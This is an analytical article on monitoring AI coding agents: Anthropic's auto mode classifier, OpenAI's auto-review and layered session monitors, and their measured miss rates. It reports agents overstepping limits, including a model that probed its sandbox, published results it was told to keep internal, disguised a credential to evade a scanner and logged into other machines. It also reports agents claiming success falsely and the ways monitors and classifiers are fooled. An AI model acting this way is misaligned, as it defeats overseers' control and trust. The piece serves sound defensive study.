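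Suppose the second model finds errors in 12% of the unlabelled items. If it finds errors in 10% of the labelled items when the true rate is 14%, the estimate for the unlabelled items is raised by 4 percentage points, to 16%. The monitor raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the average error since monitoring began has exceeded the original level by more than a set tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering language model, not a safety classifier. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, 220 steps late. A monitor that used only the labelled items raised its alarm at step 530, so adding the unlabelled items saved about 30 labels. Part of the delay arises because the average includes the early period of low error, so a model that had worked well for months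 could take much longer to trigger an alarm.

A few hundred labels are enough when errors are fairly common. But if one action in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no harmful actions, so it can't show whether the catch rate has fallen. The company would have to label more of the actions with suspicious scores and adjust its estimate because the sample is no longer random. Even then, it would learn little about harmful actions that the monitor scores as safe.

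### Layers that miss the same things

If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. This is true only if their misses are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same items:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is zero, only the product remains. Correlation arises easily because some harmful actions are hard for any monitor to recognise.

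*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested monitoring layers on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were judges, general language models asked for a verdict on each action.

| Pair | Each misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
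| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding the rules to the Opus judge cut its misses by a factor of eight, but adding the Haiku judge only halved them. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses. Judges from different companies were not clearly better. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure.

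A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. One judge appeared to miss only 1.4% of harmful actions because it referred many of them to a human. Without anyone to review those cases, its miss rate is 9.8%.

Yang's result does not prove that rules and judges fail independently. So few actions got past both that the margins of error are wide, and the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set they were not written for. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the defences, and someone who knew the rules could deliberately avoid them.

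False alarms also accumulate across layers, since any one layer can block a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around an open model. They estimated from measurements of each safeguard alone that the whole stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. A company therefore has to test the complete stack for both false alarms and misses.

### Repeated attempts

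If each of an attacker's attempts has a chance *q* of getting past every layer, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each attempt were a random draw from Yang's harmful actions, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the two judges within about 13 attempts. The attacker would need more than 50 attempts to have the same chance against the rules and one judge.

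Anthropic has published attack success rates for single and repeated attempts on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. After 100 attempts in which the attacker could adapt, the success rate was 5–6%. The formula gives 9.5% for *q* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, so the measured rate is lower than independent attempts would produce, even though adapting should help the attacker.

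Rounding could explain the whole difference, because a single-attempt rate of 0.057% also rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.5% after 100 attempts. The difference could also arise because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks never succeeded on 93 tasks in 100 and succeeded 1.4% of the time on the other seven, the average single-attempt rate would still be about 0.1%, but attackers would succeed on only 5.3% of tasks within 100 attempts. In that case, the company would do best to find and fix the weak tasks. Limiting the number of attempts helps under either explanation. With *q* = 0.1%, an attacker whom the company stops after ten attempts has about a 1% chance of success.

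## Checking tool calls before they run

The simplest check on an agent's tool calls is a person who approves or refuses them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But people also reject plans because they would rather build something another way, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they catch dangerous commands, which would take an experiment to find out.

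### What paid testers approved

Anthropic paid for the study of 1,053 testers. A research vendor recruited them for what looked like a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

Overall, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode refused 89%. The testers refused about 17% of those early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the best evidence so far for approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Part of the drop could instead reflect which testers got that far, because those who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read.

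The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the commands were plainly dangerous, which made the classifier's task easy, and Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from the study.

In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, but the rest still went to a person. Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*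 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed all commands that begin with "python".

These habits matter when judging an automated check. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who has switched the checks off, but concedes it is arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### How auto mode decides

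Auto mode lets the agent read files, search them and move around the code without review, because these actions change nothing. The user's own permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic admits its list of such rules can't be complete.

Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts them because checking each edit would slow down ordinary coding and developers can review the edits later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

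The classifier is a general language model with written instructions. In March 2026 the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Otherwise, the call runs. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the server can reuse most of the computation from the first.

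The instructions have a fixed part and three parts that customers can edit:

- The description of the environment lists the services and storage that count as the customer's own. By default it contains only the code repository in which the agent is working.
- The block rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs, searching for usable passwords and changing jobs that the agent didn't create.
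- The exceptions permit harmless actions that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

The classifier checks the block rules, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions are to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It treats joined commands as one action.

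When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry only once. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user. If there is no user interface, Claude Code ends the process.

The limit on refusals matters because an agent can keep trying after it is refused. In March, Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for the classifier. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. The true figure is likely lower, because attempts at the same goal are probably too similar to be independent.

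### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to explain itself, because an agent that wrongly justifies a bad action could persuade the classifier with the same reasoning. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the action, or that a file surely belonged to it. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because attackers plant instructions in web pages and files, and the classifier can't follow instructions it doesn't receive.

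In the branch-deletion case, the classifier receives the user's request to "clean up old branches", the command that lists the branches on the shared server, and the command that deletes those matching a pattern. It does not receive the resulting list or any assurance from the agent that nobody needs the branches. The request did not mention the server, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent can then delete only the branches on the user's own machine, or ask the user. If the user replies that the shared branches should go too, the classifier also receives that reply and should allow a second attempt.

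The arrangement works less well when the user authorises deletion, but only of their own branches, because the classifier may need the list, which it doesn't receive, to tell who owns a branch. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When it tried adding the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, possibly because the longer transcript let the agent's own account influence the verdict more. Withholding the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

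Anthropic has since found a partial workaround for this problem. According to the company, by August auto mode was giving the classifier some facts directly, so the classifier didn't have to rely on the agent's description of them. The classifier receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Auto mode also checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there.

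### Screening what tools return

The agent still reads everything its tools return, so planted text can mislead it even if the classifier never receives that text. Auto mode therefore runs a second detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, on web pages, file contents, command output and responses from outside tools before the agent receives them. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to what the user asked.

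The probe does not remove the suspicious text, so it works only if the agent heeds the warning. If the agent follows the planted instructions anyway, the classifier can still block the resulting action. For example, a file might contain instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address for checking. The classifier isn't given the file, but it can detect that the user never asked for the transfer. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to get past both layers than either alone. That is plausible, but neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a catch rate for the probe by itself. The probe also scans only what tools return, so it offers no protection when a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, as an employee did in the February exercise.

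### When one agent delegates to another

A coding agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. The sub-agent's session then has the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so a classifier that relies on the user's messages can mistake anything the first agent asks for as authorised. If the first agent told a sub-agent to delete every old branch on the server, a classifier that read only the sub-agent's session would conclude that the user had consented, even if the user never asked for it.

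Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, while the user's request is still visible, and can refuse the handover. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its full list of actions, in case something the sub-agent read diverted it. If that review finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. By then the sub-agent's actions have already run, although the classifier had to allow each one first.

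Sub-agents that work in the background can't easily ask a person for permission. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code turns their permission prompts into refusals. Each background sub-agent keeps its own count of refusals, so one sub-agent's blocked attempts don't count toward another's limit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), running the main agent in auto mode overrides the permission mode a developer has set for a sub-agent, so a sub-agent set to ask before each step would no longer do so.

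### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections and reported the error rate after each stage.

| Collection | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

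Of the real tool calls, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 and the two stages together about 40, so the second stage cleared some 95% of the false alarms. It also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic could have missed fewer of both by dropping the second stage, but the system would then have blocked roughly one harmless call in twelve.

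The 17% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%, which accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate on new overeager actions may well be higher. The 1,000 leaks give a narrower interval, roughly 4% to 7%, but they were invented and may differ from real leaks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, and the classifier allowed it. In other cases, the weak evidence was the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits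 outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls used to calculate the 0.4% false-alarm rate include file reads and edits, which never reach the classifier. If they do, the rate among the calls the classifier judged is higher.

### Attacks by Apollo Research

Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

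On that separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this slightly overstates the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the separate set, the new one missed about 8% of it. That is still an improvement on unfamiliar attacks, though Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless calls.

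At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, they would cause at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls. Someone would have to examine the refused calls to know how many were dangerous.

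### No successes in 72 scenarios

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios containing text planted to cause serious harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data, and ran each ten times. It did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The table gives Anthropic's reported results with and without an automated check on actions.

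| Agent | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode accounts for very little of the Claude result. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. The models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test can barely measure what it adds. Automated review had a clearer effect in the Codex test, where it reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42.

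Zero successes also doesn't rule out risk. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%, but they included ten repeats of each attack. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who can adapt to the model in use may succeed where these attacks failed.

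The test also left out the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser tools, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs made. Willison (2026) would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. He had predicted a coding-agent disaster in 2026 and hoped he was wrong.

### Comparing flagged sessions

The other August comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, drawn only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant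 at least seven on a ten-point scale, where seven is comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. A difference of this kind is possible because auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which gives the systems more to flag. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have been working on different tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so the comparison only weakly supports its claim that auto mode prevents harm.

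### Misses on ambiguous requests

The least favourable result for auto mode comes from researchers outside Anthropic. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear general purpose but limits that were easy to overstep. The agent had to delete code branches or stored files, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, or restart services. In each case, the authorised targets were alongside similar ones that the user had not authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel their old job for ticket 4812 when the cluster also held a colleague's job for the same ticket.

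The researchers ran the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in containers with simulated commands and examined the 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

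Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions (95% interval: 74% to 87%). It allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe branch deletions, although Anthropic gives deleting branches after a vague cleanup request as an example of what the classifier should stop. It also allowed 17 of the 32 unsafe job cancellations, another of Anthropic's examples.

Differences between the requests in the two tests explain much of the gap between 81% and 17%. Someone had already refused or flagged each of Anthropic's 52 actions, whereas Ji and colleagues counted every action on an unauthorised target, including ones that looked routine. A command to delete one branch looks the same whoever owns the branch, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that might show who does. It seems to have relied on the size of the operation instead. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named one target and 78%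 when the request covered a broad group, although part of that difference comes from the mix of tasks.

File edits explain the rest. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often opened the file in which the simulation recorded its stored objects and deleted the entries. These edits skipped the classifier because the file was inside the project. This part of the result is somewhat artificial, since editing a local file doesn't normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some companies describe their servers and databases in project files, and a bad edit there can cause damage as soon as another program applies it. The exemption for project files was still in place in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) tested.

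The 70% miss rate avoids this problem because it counts only actions that the classifier checked, and it is still four times Anthropic's figure. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, but a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their result to ordinary work, because they designed the requests to be hard and used a single model. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, though none of the changes it described in August obviously gives the classifier information about who owns a branch.

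Auto mode's many refusals made little difference to the outcome of these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a gain of four tasks. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where auto mode stopped some unauthorised restarts of live systems but also blocked 13 of the 40 legitimate restarts.

In *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much different defences let agents do, the researchers put instructions for particular calls in the user's own message, and auto mode allowed every call. This is correct for most calls, because users may decide what happens to their own files. But if an attacker controls that message, much of the protection is lost. The exceptions are the few actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should refuse no matter who asks.

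Researchers have reported ways past the classifier, and Anthropic claims only that auto mode reduces risk, without calling it a security boundary.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own version, auto-review, in April 2026. In Codex, commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without review. To go beyond those limits, for example to connect to a blocked address or write outside the project, the agent must request permission, and a second agent decides in place of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews a request and does not loosen the sandbox's limits.

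Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
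|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, sub-agents, file changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use a tool that requires approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results |
| Refusals before the agent stops | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |

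OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning, and its reviewer can look things up, though it rarely does. It may therefore be able to find out who owns a branch. But it also reads the agent's explanations and text that an attacker could have planted. Anthropic's classifier did worse with that extra material, but this finding comes from one classifier and one small set of actions and may not hold for OpenAI's reviewer.

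In OpenAI's tests, auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block and that they often agreed with auto-review. These figures are not comparable with the 83% that Anthropic reports for real overeager actions, because synthetic cases can be easier or harder than real ones.

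Codex users can approve an action the reviewer has refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account when it checks the retry, and can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't allow users to make that decision.

Auto-review checks nothing that happens inside the sandbox, so, like auto mode, it doesn't check edits to project files. Trębacz and colleagues also report that OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, and that catching it would take other methods, such as monitors that read the model's reasoning. The 5.83% comes from Trajectory Labs' July test of a version that, according to Anthropic, OpenAI replaced about a week before Anthropic published the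 comparison.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, recommended using it in isolated environments because the classifier could still allow some risky actions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, but the August announcement does not repeat the advice about isolation. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the classifier is now the main check on shell commands for many users.

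In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on the same plans. Anthropic says it used the findings from its August article to improve auto mode in all its products, but it noted that the article's data applied only to Claude Code. Much of that data involves shell commands and code repositories, whereas an office assistant is more likely to cause harm by sending a message to the wrong person or changing a shared document.

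By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Claude Code still started in manual mode when developers ran it from a script or built it into their own software, and in configurations for American health-privacy law.

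## Monitoring whole agent sessions

Auto mode and auto-review take earlier messages into account, but they decide on one action at a time. A session monitor assesses where a whole series of actions is leading, so it can detect harm that an agent spreads over several steps and clear an action that looks bad only in isolation.

### What a sequence reveals

Suppose an agent searches a project for passwords, compresses a folder and then connects to an unfamiliar address. Developers do each of these things for ordinary reasons, but together they look like theft. Probability theory describes how such weak evidence adds up. If each step has a ratio *L* that compares how often it occurs in harmful and harmless sessions, then:

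odds of harm after *n* steps = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

If one session in 1,000 is harmful and each suspicious step is three times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, one such step raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is too little to justify an alert. Five of them raise it to about 20%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an agent often takes several of them for the same innocent reason, so the real increase is smaller.

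Context can also make an alarming message look less sinister. In one session inside OpenAI, an automated process asked a coding agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually answered with text that resembled a prompt injection, including a demand to delete login keys. Read alone, the message looks like an attack on the user. OpenAI attributed it to extreme confusion, which is plausible given the hundreds of identical questions. A program that obeyed the demand would still have done the same damage.

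The chain of thought can show why an agent acted. An agent that deletes a colleague's branches may have assumed that they belonged to the user, or it may have noted that they didn't and deleted them anyway to finish the task. The commands are identical in both cases, but the second is much more worrying. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. However, the agent's account could sway the monitor's judgment, which is why Anthropic keeps such text from auto mode's classifier. A session monitor should use the reasoning as evidence of what the agent intended and check any factual claims against other sources.

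### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, set to reason at length. It received everything the agent had read and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought, and rated the severity of anything suspicious. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes of the end of the session, which is quick for an investigation but too late to prevent the action.

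The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get past other checks, started copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said the agents were too eager to complete their tasks, and that it had found no sign of other goals such as self-preservation.

Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from employees' deliberate tests. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised the worst cases.

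OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every case employees reported on their own, as well as some that nobody had reported. This doesn't show what share of misbehavior the monitor catches, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents misbehave in 100 sessions, blatantly in 30 and subtly in 70. Employees report 20 of the blatant cases. The monitor catches all 30 blatant cases and 14 of the subtle ones. It has flagged every case that employees reported, but only 44% of all cases. Employees' reports would give a fair estimate only if the cases they noticed were no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. A company can avoid this problem by planting a known number of incidents, including some designed to escape notice, and counting how many the monitor flags.

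Another concern is that a company's newest model, when used to monitor agents built on the same model, might not report itself if it were deliberately working against its developers. OpenAI says it also runs other monitors over each session, including older models. These help, but Yang's tests of language-model judges suggest that a second judge adds less than its own catch rate implies, because judges tend to miss the same actions.

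OpenAI said the monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

### The long-running model

By July, OpenAI had an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods, and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the problems that arose when employees began using it. The model often kept trying when it reached a limit of the sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

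In one case, employees gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub project. The model followed the challenge's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its result. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. To prevent the disclosure, a monitor would have had to raise the alarm during that hour.

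In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the server that graded submissions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential in the model's code, so the model disguised the credential. Checking each step separately would reveal little wrong, but the whole session showed a second attempt at the same forbidden goal after the first was blocked. The model's intent was clear because it wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

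OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models tended to forget instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added the monitor that examines a session as it develops and can pause it. The user can then inspect the session and resume it if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The reconstructions were imperfect, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. Because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these same incidents, the test shows that they worked on known failures but is much weaker evidence that they would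 catch new ones.

The severity ratings also deserve some scepticism. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second coding agent with its safety checks turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines. It got into some of its user's machines but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In a third, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, and only a time-out kept the command from running. These cases did little damage, but in the last two that was partly because the actions failed. A rating based on what the model attempted would be higher, and would be a better guide to what it might do next time.

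OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt harmless work less often.

### The layered system

Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking skills. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors weren't running on that test. The immediate problem was therefore coverage, which a more accurate monitor wouldn't have fixed.

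OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a broader system. It covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, Sol's more capable successor, it covers all tool use. Activation probes score every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in time.

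A second OpenAI announcement, on 29 October, described the stages in more detail. The table is based on Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*.

| Layer | Who or what examines the activity | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal numbers |
| 1 | A language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls |
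| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, and code run in isolation to test a suspicion |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, then people | Session records compared with network logs, other system data and past incidents |

Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The security investigator looks for events that someone may have to stop, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger.

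OpenAI set the probes to flag a lot of activity, accepting many false alarms. It is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Such a sample lets a company estimate how many cases the probes miss. If the later layers confirm two real cases in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 40 in total. If they confirm none, the probes could still have missed nearly 60, at 95% confidence. The estimate also leaves out any cases that the later layers fail to detect.

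Internal Codex sessions and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. There, the language model examines them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. An agent can work for a long time between those points, so OpenAI is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes.

### Cost and evidence

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much compute as running it, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. Probes use almost no compute, so most of the 20% probably comes from the language models in the later layers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. The company has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much compute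 monitoring uses overall.

The best evidence for the system is a live case from September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to NDTV Profit, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face itself, plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring because of this incident, and Diario TI notes that no outsider has published a check of the replay. Two successful detections also don't establish how often the system fails.

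OpenAI published no catch rates in October. It reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, though it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. False alarms are still so frequent that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake staff at night.

OpenAI also runs a version of the system to monitor customers who use its most capable models with tools. Its staff don't routinely review these customers' flagged sessions. Where the product allows it, the monitor pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. This protects privacy, but alerting the user does little good if the user is directing the harm.

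### Agents that falsely report success

An agent can also mislead a session monitor without breaking any rule. A customer-service agent may tell a customer it has processed a refund when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and examines it in 9,876 sessions from a customer-service benchmark, using agents from eight model families. Software checked the database at the end of each session, so whether a session counted as a success didn't depend on what the agent said. The agents failed in 1,730 sessions, and in 616 of those they claimed to have succeeded.

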